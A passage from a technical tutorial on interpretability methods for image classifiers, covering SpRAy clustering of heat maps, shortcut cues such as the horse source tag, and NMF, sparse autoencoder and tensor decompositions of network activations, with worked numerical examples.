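Step 3 compares maps position by position, so SpRAy has some of the same trouble as averaging when an object's position varies between images. The distance between the bird maps (the square root of the summed squared differences) is 1.50 for images 1 and 3, 1.54 for images 2 and 3, and 2.15 for images 1 and 2. A beak contributes most of the score in both images 1 and 2, but their maps are the furthest apart because the beaks are in different corners. With k = 1, images 1 and 2 both link to image 3, and the eigenvalues of 0, 1 and 3 indicate a single group. SpRAy is better suited to cues that appear in the same place across images, such as a tag in a corner.

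The best-known result concerns horses. For the Fisher-vector classifier, SpRAy separated four strategies:

- a horse and rider;
- a source tag in upright photographs;
- a source tag in wide photographs;
- hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping.

About a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag. When the researchers removed it from a photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they added it to a picture of a sports car, it classified the car as a horse. They had already found the tag by inspecting maps by hand, so this result mainly shows that SpRAy can recover a known shortcut.

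The convolutional network did not use the tag. Removing it left the network's output virtually unchanged, and the network's horse maps formed one connected group. Average precision for horses was 80.5% for the Fisher-vector classifier and 81.6% for the network, so accuracy did not reveal that only one of them used the tag. This difference is easily lost when the example is cited. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) lists the tag among examples of shortcuts in a discussion of deep networks, without mentioning which model used it.

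SpRAy found a new shortcut that the convolutional network used to recognise aeroplanes. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edge. When the photograph shows an aeroplane in the sky, this usually adds plain blue bands at the top and bottom. One small group of heat maps was hottest on these bands, a pattern nobody had noticed when inspecting maps of all 20 classes by hand.

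The researchers then changed the padding to test the hypothesis that the group of maps had suggested, and the results confirmed it. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score most, and sky-blue padding lowered it much less. On photographs without aeroplanes, plain padding of a suitable colour raised the score, and raised it more when the bands were at the top and bottom than at the sides. The researchers also found that the network relied mainly on the aeroplanes themselves, so the bands were an additional cue.

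Later work changed some of the steps. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses the eigenvectors from step 5 to plot the maps in two dimensions, so that a person can look for groups. Delzer and Bender recommend relevance maps from deeper layers when two cues occupy the same pixels, such as an object's shape and a colour cast over the whole picture. A pixel map cannot separate these cues, but different channels in those layers may respond to them.

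Delzer and Bender also tried using SpRAy to label images that contained a spurious cue, and found that it worked poorly for complex features and very rare groups. The problem with rare groups is partly due to the graph. With 1,000 maps, k is about 7, so a group of seven or fewer images must have links to images outside it and can't appear as a separate group. A lower k would allow smaller groups but would also accidentally split large ones more often.

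### Convincing results from an untrained network

Gene data avoid the problem of moving objects, because each gene is in the same position in every input. In *Prediction-to-Pathway Tracing*, Grundy (2026) trained a network with convolution and attention to recognise 33 tumour types from the activity of 60,660 genes, and it reached 93.1% accuracy. Grundy then ranked the genes for each tumour type by gradient × input, which multiplies each gene's measured activity by the gradient of the score.

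The rankings looked right, with well-known markers of the tissue where a tumour began, such as KLK3 for the prostate and ALB for the liver. They also had 54 statistically significant associations with published gene sets, compared with an average of 14.9 for random genes with similar activity. Many studies would conclude from this alone that the network had learned the biology.

Grundy repeated the analysis with untrained networks and with a ranking by average gene activity, which used no network. Both also gave significant associations that were specific to the tumour type and matched its tissue. Gradient × input includes the input as a factor, so genes that are very active in the liver can rank highly for liver tumours even when the weights are random. The associations therefore can't show what the trained network learned.

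A perturbation test did distinguish between the rankings. The study replaced the ten highest-ranked genes for each tumour type and measured how much the trained classifier's margin for the correct type fell.

| Source of the ranking | Fall in margin |
|---|---|
| Trained network, integrated gradients | 29.3 |
| Trained network, gradient × input | 28.6 |
| Untrained network | 19.9 |
| Average gene activity | 17.1 |
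| Trained network, plain gradient | less than 1 |
| Random genes with similar activity | less than 1 |

Average activity, which requires no explanation method, achieved 60% of the 28.6 fall, so the fall is less impressive than it looks alone. The lists of marker genes were also unstable. Their mean overlap (shared genes divided by all the genes on either list) was 0.20 between model configurations and 0.23 between random initialisations. For two lists of ten genes, an overlap of 0.20 means sharing only three or four. The ranking can therefore describe one trained network fairly well and still be a poor guide to which genes matter in general.

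### Errors that more images do not remove

Combining heat maps reduces errors that vary randomly from image to image, but not errors that the maps share. In the version of the bird network that could not use its bottom row, Grad-CAM still put 0.25 on each water cell. The average of a thousand such maps would give the water the same false relevance, and SpRAy could wrongly group images as ones the network recognised by their water. Using more images would make the mistake look better supported, so the saliency method has to pass faithfulness tests on single images before its maps are combined.

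Agreement between attribution methods is weak evidence that they are right, because they can share an error. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, changed internal features of the language model GPT-2 and measured the effect on its output. Three attribution methods agreed fairly well with one another (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) but poorly with the measured effects.

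They also found that averaging can lose the direction of an effect. Among the features active in a given sentence, scores calculated for that sentence had a correlation of 0.09 to 0.14 with the signed effects of removing each feature. Scores averaged over many sentences had a correlation of −0.31 to −0.44. The averaged scores did at least as well for the size of the effects. The same loss could occur with images if a region supports a class in some photographs and counts against it in others, so positive and negative values are worth averaging separately.

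Finished heat maps no longer separate the channels, so averaging or grouping heat maps cannot identify the patterns themselves. Identifying them requires factorising the original activations.

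## Factorising the activations of many images as a table

To find patterns that recur across images, we can put all their activations into one table and approximate it as the sum of a few components. Each component has one set of channel weights, shared by all the images, and a strength at every position of every image. Component 3 is therefore the same combination of channels in every image, which it would not be if we decomposed each image separately.

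### The procedure

The usual choice of factorisation is NMF. Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, were to their knowledge the first to apply it to the activations of a trained network. The steps are:

1. Choose a set of images, for example several hundred from one class.
2. Choose a layer, usually the last convolutional one, and record its activations after ReLU.
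3. Write the channel vector at each position of each image as one row of a table A, with the channels as columns. A thousand images on a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 channels give 49,000 rows and 2,048 columns.
4. Choose the rank k, which is the number of components, and factorise the table as A ≈ UV. U has one row per position and one column per component, and holds the strengths. V has one row per component and holds the channel weights.
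5. Cut each column of U into one grid per image. This gives every component a heat map for every image.
6. Enlarge the maps, using the same colour scale for a component in all the images.

NMF looks for the U and V that

minimise ‖A − UV‖² with U ≥ 0 and V ≥ 0,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries. There is no direct formula for the answer, so the software starts from positive numbers and improves U and V in turn. Collins and colleagues used Lee and Seung's multiplicative updates,

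U ← U ∘ (AVᵀ) / (UVVᵀ)

V ← V ∘ (UᵀA) / (UᵀUV),

where ∘ and / work entry by entry. If the current approximation is too small somewhere, the ratio is above 1 and the entry grows. The updates never increase the error or make an entry negative. An entry that starts at zero stays there, which is why the starting values should be positive.

In the three-image example, the table has 12 rows and 3 columns. Two rows are (4, 2, 0), four are (0, 1, 2) and six are all zeros. Suppose V already holds p = (2, 1, 0) and q = (0, 1, 2), and every strength starts at 1. For a beak cell, the first update of U gives strengths of 1.67 for p and 0.33 for q, and the second gives 1.92 and 0.20. They are approaching 2 and 0, which reproduce the cell exactly. The finished factorisation has no error, and its strengths fold back into these maps:

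| | Component p, "beak" | Component q, "water" |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 2 at the top left | 1 in each bottom cell |
| Image 2 | 2 at the top right | 0 everywhere |
| Image 3 | 0 everywhere | 1 in each bottom cell |

### Following a pattern that moves

The beak is in different corners of images 1 and 2, but one component covers both because the table doesn't record where each row came from. Shuffling the rows would shuffle the strengths in the same way and leave the channel weights unchanged.

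If we instead gave each image a single row of 12 numbers, one for each combination of position and channel, the two beaks would fall in different columns. An exact factorisation would then need three components: beak at the top left, beak at the top right, and water. On a 7 × 7 grid, a beak that could appear anywhere might need 49 components. Averaging heat maps by position has the same weakness.

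Collins and colleagues used this property for co-localisation, the task of finding the object shared by a set of photographs. They took a network already trained on ImageNet, factorised the activations for each class of PASCAL VOC 2007 with k = 1, and drew a box around the largest connected region of each map. A box counted as correct if its overlap with a true box was more than half of the area the two covered together. On average 42.9% of the boxes were correct, or 43.5% after smoothing the maps to follow edges in the image. This was a record in 2018, slightly above the 42.0% of the best earlier method in their comparison, and the method was much simpler than its competitors. Results by class ranged from 79% for cats to 4% for chairs. The components can therefore follow objects, but the factorisation never uses the class score, so a good box is not evidence that the network relied on what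 is inside it.

### Why the answer is unique in the example

We can reorder or rescale the components of a factorisation without changing the product, for instance by doubling p and halving its strengths. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) therefore treats a factorisation as unique if it can be changed only in these two ways. To compare the strengths of different components, we first have to fix the scale. If each set of channel weights sums to 1, the strengths in the example become 6 on the beak and 3 on each water cell.

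Apart from order and scale, p and q are the only answer with two components. All the rows are combinations of p and q, so in an exact factorisation each component must also have the form

ap + bq = (2a, a + b, 2b).

Channel 1 depends only on a, because q is zero there, and channel 3 depends only on b, because p is zero there. Neither a nor b can be negative, so each component is p, q or a mixture of the two. The beak cells contain no q, and non-negative strengths can't cancel the q in a mixture, so one component must be p. By the same argument, the water cells require the other component to be q.

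The argument works only if each component has a channel that no other component uses and a position where no other component occurs. Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tensor Decompositions via Positive Scattering*, call this condition two-sided separability and obtain it as the table case of a more general uniqueness theorem.

If either part fails, NMF can return different patterns. Suppose every cell contained both patterns, as in 2p + q = (4, 3, 2) and p + 2q = (2, 3, 4). NMF could return p and q, but it could also return (4, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 4) with no error. Or suppose the patterns had no zeros, for example (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2). We could then replace the first with (1.5, 0.5, 0), because adding half of the second gives back the original.

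ReLU helps because it produces many exact zeros. Collins and colleagues point out in a poster on their method that a zero in the table means every component has either zero strength at that position or zero weight in that channel, which rules out many alternative factorisations. Still, *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* notes that real data easily violate separability. It describes a weaker condition, "sufficiently scattered", that also guarantees uniqueness when both U and V meet it. Roughly, the rows must spread widely enough towards the edges of the non-negative region, but no row needs to contain one component alone.

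These results concern exact factorisations, but real activations fit only approximately. The updates can also stop at different solutions from different starting values, so anyone relying on the components has to compare them across runs first.

### One problem, four sets of constraints

NMF is one of several ways to find components. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) shows that the main methods all minimise ‖A − UV‖² and differ only in the constraints they place on U and V. It compares three of these methods on the last layer of three convolutional networks. The figures here are for ResNet-50, averaged over ten ImageNet classes.

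| Method | Constraint | Relative error | Share of strengths that are zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Channel weights of different components at right angles | 0.54 | 0% |
| NMF | No negative strengths or weights | 0.57 | 44% |
| k-means | One component per row, with strength 1 | 0.66 | 95% |
| Sparse autoencoder | A trained network computes the strengths, and only a few may be above zero | – | – |

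PCA has the smallest error because no other sum of k components can approximate a table better, but its components are hard to interpret. Like the SVD of image 1, PCA can't return both the beak and the water pattern, because they overlap in channel 2. Without centring, it gives the same directions as for image 1 alone: (0.85, 0.50, 0.16), which is mostly beak with some water, and (−0.33, 0.28, 0.90), which is water minus some beak. A beak cell is then 4.4 times the first direction minus 0.8 times the second.

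The mixing is even clearer if we first pool each image into one row of channel means: (1, 1, 1), (1, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 1). Standard PCA, with centring, then finds the directions (1, 0, −1) and (1, 1, 1), which are beak minus water and beak plus water. Centring can also cause PCA to overlook a feature that all the images share. Fel and colleagues give the example of a dog's head, which adds little to the variance if every image shows one.

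K-means sorts the rows into groups and represents each row by the average of its group. These averages look like real activations, but k-means can't represent a row as a combination of two patterns. In the pooled table, image 1 has both a beak and water and is equally far from images 2 and 3, so with two groups its assignment is arbitrary. Two groups are also too few for the 12 individual cells. The best grouping separates the beak cells from the rest but puts the water cells with the empty ones, because giving the empty cells their own group would require a third.

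NMF falls between the two. Its error is close to PCA's, and it can combine several components in one row, but only by adding them. Since components can't cancel each other out, this encourages components that correspond to parts. Fel and colleagues recommend NMF as a compromise and found that its components were more consistent than PCA's across different samples of images.

Non-negative strengths also depend on one another. *Sparks of Explainability* notes that PCA computes its strengths linearly from the activations, while NMF and k-means do not. If we multiplied a water cell, (0, 1, 2), by the beak weights and added up the products, we would get 1, which wrongly suggests that some beak is present. NMF fits the two strengths together and gives beak a strength of 0, because water explains the whole cell. We can use the same calculation for an image outside the original set by keeping V fixed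 and finding the non-negative strengths that best fit the new activations.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that computes each component's strength from the activations, sets most strengths to zero, and uses the rest to rebuild the activations as a weighted sum of components. It trains on small batches, so it can handle far more rows than standard NMF software. It often has more components than the layer has channels.

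Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025, *Archetypal SAE*) trained SAEs on activations from the convolutional network ConvNeXt. Each pass through the full ImageNet dataset covered more than 60 million positions. ConvNeXt's activations can be negative, so they compared the SAEs with two relaxed versions of NMF that accept negative values. With the same number of active components, the SAEs reconstructed the activations more accurately, but their components varied more between runs.

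The SAEs' smaller error did not mean they separated objects better. In another test, the researchers made collages of four objects, ran them through ResNet-50 and pooled the activations. They gave each method as many components as there were kinds of object in the set (9 to 20), and checked how well the best component for each object indicated whether that object was present.

| Method | Accuracy on ResNet-50 |
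|---|---|
| k-means | 76% |
| Ordinary SAEs | 80–82% |
| PCA | 83% |
| Semi-NMF, which allows negative channel weights | 83% |
| Archetypal SAE | 96% |

Most of these figures are less impressive than they look because each collage shows only four of the objects, so always answering "absent" would be right 56–80% of the time, depending on the size of the set. The archetypal SAE did much better because of an extra constraint that each component must be a weighted average of real activations. The choice of constraint therefore mattered more here than the choice between NMF and an SAE.

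SAEs also don't guarantee components with a single meaning. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) found some components for recognisable aircraft structures in a ConvNeXt classifier and others that mixed several patterns. For a few hundred images and a layer with ReLU, NMF is a simpler place to start. An SAE is more useful when the table is too big for NMF or when you want hundreds of components.

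### Choosing the images, and whole images or crops

The components can only capture patterns in the sampled images. Most studies factorise one class at a time, which reveals detailed parts of that class but can't show whether the same pattern appears in another class. Including images that the network wrongly assigned to the class makes it easier to find the patterns behind its mistakes.

In *Conceptualizing Uncertainty*, Roberts, Schulz and colleagues (2025) divided images by how certain a ResNet-50 classifier was and ran NMF separately on patches from each group, using 55 components for the certain images and 35 for the uncertain ones. Some components from the uncertain group responded to blur and other image noise, and their strengths identified damaged images better than the network's overall uncertainty did. NMF would not have found these components in a sample of clean, confidently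 classified photographs.

The rows can come from whole images or from crops. With whole images, each row is one position in the feature maps. One run of the network gives all of an image's rows, and the strengths can be reshaped directly into heat maps. But receptive fields are large, so a row can reflect parts of the image well outside its cell. With crops, as in CRAFT, the network processes each crop separately, and the layer's average over the crop becomes one row. Nothing outside the crop can affect the row, but an enlarged crop may look unlike the images the network trained on.

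Averaging over a crop can also mix patterns. If cropping did not alter the activations, the left half of image 1 would average to (2, 1.5, 1), which is p + 0.5q. NMF can still separate the two patterns if other crops contain only a beak or only water. If every beak crop also contains water, the crops don't meet the condition for a unique answer, even though the individual cells would have. An older method, ACE, cuts out irregular segments instead of rectangles and groups them with k-means, but Fel and colleagues warn that the segments could bias the explanation.

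### Choosing the rank

In the example, a rank of 1 merges the two patterns into one component with weights (0.85, 0.50, 0.16). Its map is 4.4 on each beak and 0.8 on each water cell, and it leaves 31% of the table's squared size unexplained. A rank of 2 leaves nothing unexplained. A rank of 3 can't improve on that, so the extra component has to split an existing pattern, for instance by giving the beaks in images 1 and 2 separate components with identical channel weights.

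A plot of the error against the rank would bend sharply at 2. Real layers seldom have such a clear bend, so a common alternative is to check whether the network gives the same answers when UV replaces the real activations, since even a small error can change a prediction. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) started with images that ResNet-34 classified correctly, and found that for trains only 40% stayed correct after rebuilding the activations from CRAFT's components. The paper's own method adds a penalty to the NMF objective for changing the class probabilities, and kept all the answers correct.

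A factorisation can pass the check even if its rank is wrong. The merged component in the example gives bird scores of 2.04, 1.49 and 0.55, almost the same as the true 2, 1.5 and 0.5, even though it does not separate the beak from the water.

On photographs, increasing the rank tends to divide objects into smaller parts. In one set of gymnast photographs, Collins and colleagues found that a single component covered most of her body. Two components separated her midsection from her limbs, three separated arms from legs, and a fourth marked the balance beam. For motorbikes, three components split the wheels into top and bottom. With four, one component marked people, who appear in 60% of the photographs. Overlap with annotated parts was highest with three to five components, but this partly reflects how coarse the annotations were.

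Tests that measure the effect on the output favour higher ranks. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, used a variant of NMF described below. They removed components from the most to the least important and scored how quickly accuracy fell, with higher scores for a faster fall. The score rose from 0.860 with 10 components per class to 0.902 with 25 and 0.953 with 50, but 100 components raised it only to 0.956. A few components are easier to show to someone, while 25 or more give a fuller account of what the classifier receives. It is worth trying several ranks and looking for these signs:

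| What you see | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| One component marks unrelated things | Merged patterns | Raise the rank, or use single positions instead of pooled rows |
| Two components have nearly the same channel weights, or divide one object between them | A split pattern | Lower the rank, or add the two together |
| With k = 1, the map marks the background | The background is the strongest shared pattern | Raise the rank |
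| A component is strong in only a few images | Near-duplicates or a rare subject | Look at those images and enlarge the sample |

Background components should stay in the list until someone has tested their effect. A component is not a mistake just because it represents background. In the bird example, water is background, and it raises the score.

### Naming the components

NMF returns numbered components, and the simplest way to name them is to look at their heat maps. For photographs of cows and horses, Collins and colleagues chose names such as "head" and "leg" after looking at only five of about 140 images. The resulting "cow head" maps overlapped with the true heads by 41%, nearly as much as those of a model trained on labelled parts (42%). When part outlines are available, software can assign the names. The rule Collins and colleagues used named a component after a part if the component's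 strongest quarter of pixels covered more than half of that part.

Component names can also come from a model that links images and text. *CFM* (2026) compares each component with the encodings of many words and phrases and picks the closest. This requires the activations to share a space with the text encodings, so it does not work on the channels of an ordinary classifier.

Language-anchored decomposition reverses the order and fixes the names before the factorisation. Akash and colleagues published it in July 2026. The steps are:

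1. Ask a language model for 25 short visual descriptions of the class, such as "pointy ears" for a cat, and filter out near-duplicates and anything that contains the class name.
2. Draw a small red circle at each grid position of each image in turn, and use CLIP to score how well the marked image matches each description. These scores fill U.
3. Keep U fixed and find the non-negative channel weights V that best reproduce the classifier's activations.
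4. To explain an image, keep V fixed and calculate new strengths from the classifier's activations alone.

Akash and colleagues tested the method on 500 ImageNet classes with ResNet-34. In the removal test, it scored 0.902 with 25 components, compared with 0.939 for FACE and 0.808 for CRAFT. When they let NMF learn U as well, the score dropped to 0.507. They conclude that the language step leads to components that matter more to the classifier. That seems right for this comparison, but FACE scored higher without any names, so language is not the only way to find such components. On photographs of the retina, the named components scored higher than FACE, 0.954 to 0.863.

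A pattern's map may not match its name, even though the method starts from the names. If the scores in U were 1 where a pattern is present and 0 elsewhere, the bird example would correctly give channel weights of (4, 2, 0) for "beak" and (0, 1, 2) for "water". But CLIP's scores don't usually fall to zero when something is absent. With scores of 0.3 for present and 0.2 for absent, the best non-negative fit is about (4.1, 3.4, 0) for "beak" and (0, 0, 3.5) for "water". "Beak" now has all the weight on channel 2, and in step 4 its map marks each water cell 15% as strongly as the beak. The final maps are therefore worth checking against their names.

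The list of descriptions also limits what the method can find. A language model asked to describe a horse is unlikely to suggest "copyright notice in the bottom corner". If a classifier relied on such a notice, as the Fisher-vector classifier did, the method would have no component for it and would either leave the resulting activations unexplained or attribute them to another description on the list. Ordinary NMF could give the notice its own component, but a person would have to recognise what that component represented.

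## Keeping image, position and channel apart with tensor decomposition

NMF can pick out a beak in any corner of an image because its table does not record which image or position each row came from. For the same reason, it can't use the fact that water always appears at the bottom. That pattern is obvious in the folded maps of three images but easy to miss in a thousand. A tensor is an array with any number of axes, and a tensor decomposition looks for patterns along each axis without flattening the array first.

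Merging height and width into one position axis is the simplest way to start. The example then becomes an array of 3 images × 4 positions × 3 channels.

### CP decomposition

CP decomposition writes the activation of channel k at position j of image i as

Tᵢⱼₖ ≈ Σᵣ aᵢᵣ bⱼᵣ cₖᵣ.

In CP, each component r has a strength in every image (aᵢᵣ), a spatial template (bⱼᵣ) and a set of channel weights (cₖᵣ). Its map is the same in every image except for its strength, whereas NMF lets the map differ between images.

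Water suits this format, because it fills both bottom cells whenever it appears. The beak doesn't, and it needs a separate component for each corner:

| Component | Strength in images 1, 2, 3 | Template (top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right) | Channel weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 2) |
| Beak, top left | (2, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| Beak, top right | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |

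Two components can't reproduce the array, because all three images would have to be combinations of the same two blocks, and none of the images is a combination of the other two. If we use only two components and one represents the water, the other could mark one beak and leave out the second. It could also mark both top corners in each of images 1 and 2 at half strength, which gives the same error but shows beaks where there are none.

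A position axis therefore recovers fixed spatial templates. Like averaging heat maps, it suits aligned data, where it directly shows that a pattern always occurs in the same place. When objects' positions vary between images, a table with one row per position works better.

Keeping height and width as separate axes restricts the templates further. Each template is then a row profile multiplied by a column profile, so a pattern that fills only the top left and bottom right cells needs two components.

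These restrictions make CP more compact than NMF. For a thousand images on a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 channels, ten components take about 510,000 numbers to store with NMF and about 31,000 with CP.

### Alternating least squares

The standard way to fit CP is to solve for one axis at a time. Let A, B and C be the tables of image strengths, templates and channel weights, with one column per component.

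1. Choose the rank R and fill A, B and C with random positive numbers.
2. Keep B and C fixed. Each component is now a known block of positions and channels, so finding its strengths in the images is an ordinary least-squares problem. Write the array as a table T₍₁₎ with one row per image, and put each flattened block in a column of K. The solution is A = T₍₁₎K(KᵀK)⁻¹.
3. Solve for B in the same way with A and C fixed, and then for C with A and B fixed.
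4. Rescale each template and each set of channel weights to length 1, and multiply the image strengths to compensate.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the error stops falling. Run the whole procedure from several random starts and keep the result with the lowest error.

For a non-negative decomposition, use non-negative least squares in steps 2 and 3. Simply setting negative results to zero can raise the error.

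Suppose the templates and channel weights in the example are already right. The blocks don't overlap, so each strength is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the image and the block, divided by the sum of the block's squared entries. For image 1 this gives 10/10 = 1 for water, 10/5 = 2 for the top left beak and 0 for the top right beak.

No step increases the error, but the procedure can stop at a poor solution. Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel (2025), in *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks*, note that computing a CP decomposition is NP-hard in general, although methods that update one block of unknowns at a time often work well in practice. Without non-negativity, a best approximation may not even exist, because two components can grow without limit while cancelling each other. With non-negativity, a best approximation always exists and is almost always unique,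 according to *Nonnegative Canonical Tensor Decomposition with Linear Constraints* (2019). But *On Large-Scale Dynamic Topic Modeling with Nonnegative CP Tensor Decomposition* (2020) points out that this uniqueness applies to the approximation as a whole, which might still split into components in more than one way.

### When the components are unique

CP's main mathematical advantage is that its components are often unique without extra constraints. By contrast, according to *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020), a table's factorisation is unique only at rank 1 or under strong conditions, such as components at right angles.

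The best-known test is Kruskal's. It uses the k-rank of a table, which *On the Uniqueness of the Canonical Polyadic Decomposition of third-order tensors* (2013) defines as the largest number k such that every set of k columns is linearly independent. In the form given by *Canonical polyadic decomposition of third-order tensors* (2015), a decomposition with R components is unique, apart from order and scale, if

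k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2R + 2.

In the example, the three columns of image strengths are independent, and so are the three templates, so both tables have a k-rank of 3. The two beak components have the same channel weights, so the k-rank of C is only 1. The sum is 3 + 3 + 1 = 7, below the required 8. Keeping height and width separate doesn't help. *A homogeneous geometry of low-rank tensors* (2025) gives a version of the test for any number of axes. For four axes, the sum must be at least 9, but the k-ranks are 3, 1, 2 and 1, which again sum to 7.

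Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it does not prove that other solutions exist. Here they do. As *Kruskal's theorem* (2009) explains, uniqueness requires a k-rank of at least 2 on every axis, so two components with the same channel weights always break it. For example, we could replace the two beak components with these:

- strengths (1, 1, 0), template (1, 1, 0, 0) and channel weights p;
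- strengths (1, −1, 0), template (1, −1, 0, 0) and channel weights p.

The two components add up to 2p at the top left of image 1 and at the top right of image 2, and cancel elsewhere. The fit is perfect, but one component now represents "a beak in either corner" and the other represents "left rather than right".

Non-negativity rules this out. A component that covered both beaks would also put a beak in the top right of image 1, where the activations are zero, and no other component could subtract it. Each beak therefore needs its own component.

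Wang and Yuan turn this reasoning into a general test, using a condition derived from *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2021) that applies to every group of two or more components. For each axis, they count the dimensions that the group's vectors span and subtract 1, then add up the results. For a group of s components, the total must be at least 2s − 1. The two beak components span two dimensions on the image axis, two on the position axis and one on the channel axis, so their total is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, below the required 3.

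For non-negative decompositions, Wang and Yuan add a term that grows when components have little overlap. The beaks share neither an image nor a position, which makes the term infinite, so this pair passes. The other groups pass without the term, since water and either beak score the required 3 and all three components together score the required 5. The decomposition in the table is therefore the only non-negative one with three components.

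The ambiguity would return if images 1 and 2 each had beaks in both top corners, with strengths of 2 and 1 in one image and 1 and 2 in the other. One non-negative solution would have a template for each corner, and another would have a template for each image covering both corners. Adding together the components with nearly identical channel weights fixes this, as it does for a split pattern in NMF. In the example, the sum of the two beak components is the same in every exact solution, and it equals the beak component that NMF found.

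### Tucker decomposition

Tucker decomposition avoids the duplicate beak by allowing any template to combine with any set of channel weights:

Tᵢⱼₖ ≈ Σ_a Σ_b Σ_c g_abc u_ia v_jb w_kc.

The tables u, v and w hold patterns for images, positions and channels, and the number of patterns can differ between axes. The core array g records how strongly each combination of patterns occurs. CP is the special case in which only the diagonal of the core is non-zero, so each pattern combines with only one pattern from each of the other axes.

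The example needs three templates (top left, top right and bottom) but only two channel patterns, p and q. If each image counts as its own image pattern, the core has 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 entries, of which four are non-zero:

- image 1, top left, p: 2
- image 1, bottom, q: 1
- image 2, top right, p: 2
- image 3, bottom, q: 1

"Beak" is now a single channel pattern, and the core shows that it occurs in two places.

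Because of this flexibility, an unconstrained Tucker decomposition is never unique. We can multiply the channel table by any invertible matrix and the core by its inverse, and the product stays the same. For instance, p + q = (2, 2, 2) and p − q = (2, 0, −2) can replace p and q with no error. The same applies to the other axes. Software usually chooses orthogonal patterns in order of strength, as in the Tucker Saliency Map. Borsoi and colleagues describe these calculations as stable and efficient, but because the columns can be recombined, a single column of a table need not have a meaning of its own.

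Making the three tables non-negative still leaves some freedom in the decomposition. We could replace p and q with p and p + q, which also have no negative entries, and recover q as (p + q) − p by putting −1 in the core. Requiring the core to be non-negative too rules out this pair, leaving only p and q. *Efficient Nonnegative Tucker Decompositions* (2014) reported that combining non-negativity with sparsity makes Tucker decompositions much closer to unique.

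*Identifiability of Nonnegative Tucker Decompositions* (Saha, Barbarino and Gillis, 2025) gives exact conditions. An earlier theorem it cites extends the separability condition for NMF to every axis, so each pattern must have an entry where it is positive and the other patterns on that axis are zero. The theorem also requires the array to have full rank when flattened along each axis. The example satisfies both conditions. The pair p and p + q is not separable, because p + q is positive wherever p is.

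Their own theorems replace separability with the weaker "sufficiently scattered" condition and need only one flattening of the array, or a few of its slices, to have the right rank. But the procedure must choose, among all exact decompositions, one that minimises the volume of the core, measured by a determinant. Software that minimises only the fitting error does not have this guarantee. Like the results for NMF, the theorems also assume an exact fit, so they can't replace a comparison of several runs.

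### Linking pixels, layers and images

Between 2018 and 2022, Saini and Papalexakis developed a method that uses several tables with a common axis instead of one array. In *Multi-aspect Matrix Factorization based Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, they make one table Dᵢ for each colour channel of the input and one table Aⱼ for each layer they want to study. Every table has one column per image. Each row of Dᵢ is a pixel, and each row of Aⱼ is a neuron, meaning one channel at one position. They then minimise

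Σᵢ‖Dᵢ − PᵢF‖² + Σⱼ‖Aⱼ − OⱼF‖² + λ_P Σᵢ‖Pᵢ‖² + λ_O Σⱼ‖Oⱼ‖² + λ_F‖F‖²,

with no negative entries in P, O or F. F holds the strength of each component in each image and is common to all the tables. Pᵢ holds each component's pixel pattern, and Oⱼ its neuron pattern in layer j. The last three terms penalise large values.

The method uses the same kind of multiplicative updates as NMF. Each Pᵢ and Oⱼ follows the NMF rule for its own table, with the penalty added to the denominator, while F combines all the tables:

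F ← F ∘ (Σᵢ PᵢᵀDᵢ + Σⱼ OⱼᵀAⱼ) / (Σᵢ PᵢᵀPᵢF + Σⱼ OⱼᵀOⱼF + λ_F F)

A component therefore has to account for pixels and several layers at once. A table with more rows or larger values has more influence on the result, so it helps to compare the tables' row counts and values first.

Because each neuron is tied to one position, the components are fixed templates, and the moving beak again needs two components. This method is also more ambiguous than CP. With three components, it could reproduce the example exactly by making each whole image a component, which would leave image 1's beak and water in the same component. CP can't do this, because each of its components has the same channel weights at every position.

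The main experiment used a ResNet-18 classifier, about 74% accurate, trained on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes that are grouped into 20 superclasses. Saini and Papalexakis analysed three of its layers with 3,000 images and 20 components, which took less than 15 minutes. They named each component after the superclass whose images had the highest total strength. The network had not seen the superclass labels in training.

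The 2020 version of the work, *Analyzing Representations inside Convolutional Neural Networks*, lists all 20 components, including these:

| Strongest classes | Superclass name |
|---|---|
| Tulip, rose, poppy | Flowers |
| Boy, woman, girl, baby | People |
| Willow, maple, pine, oak (two components) | Trees |
| Motorcycle, bicycle, tiger | Vehicles |
| Lawn mower, camel | Large omnivores and herbivores |
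| Telephone, cockroach, cup | Household electrical devices |

Most of the components are coherent, but this naming method gives every component a tidy label, even one that mixes telephones with cockroaches. The later version shows only ten of the 20 components and omits the last three in this table.

Different components used increasingly separate sets of neurons in deeper layers of both this network and a VGG-11. Saini and Papalexakis also used F to find similar images. The 30 nearest neighbours of a mountain photograph included some from the two tree components, and those of a tulip included some from the fruit and vegetable component. Varying λ_F from 0.001 to 1 changed these relationships between images very little (similarity of at least 0.95, where 1 means identical).

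The pixel patterns show the limits of fixed templates. For the component with mountains, castles and bridges, the strongest pixels were blue at the top, green in the middle and red at the bottom, a plausible average landscape. For trees, they were in the right half, although a tree can stand anywhere in a photograph. Pixel patterns also describe brightness and colour, so the network did not necessarily need the strongest pixels.

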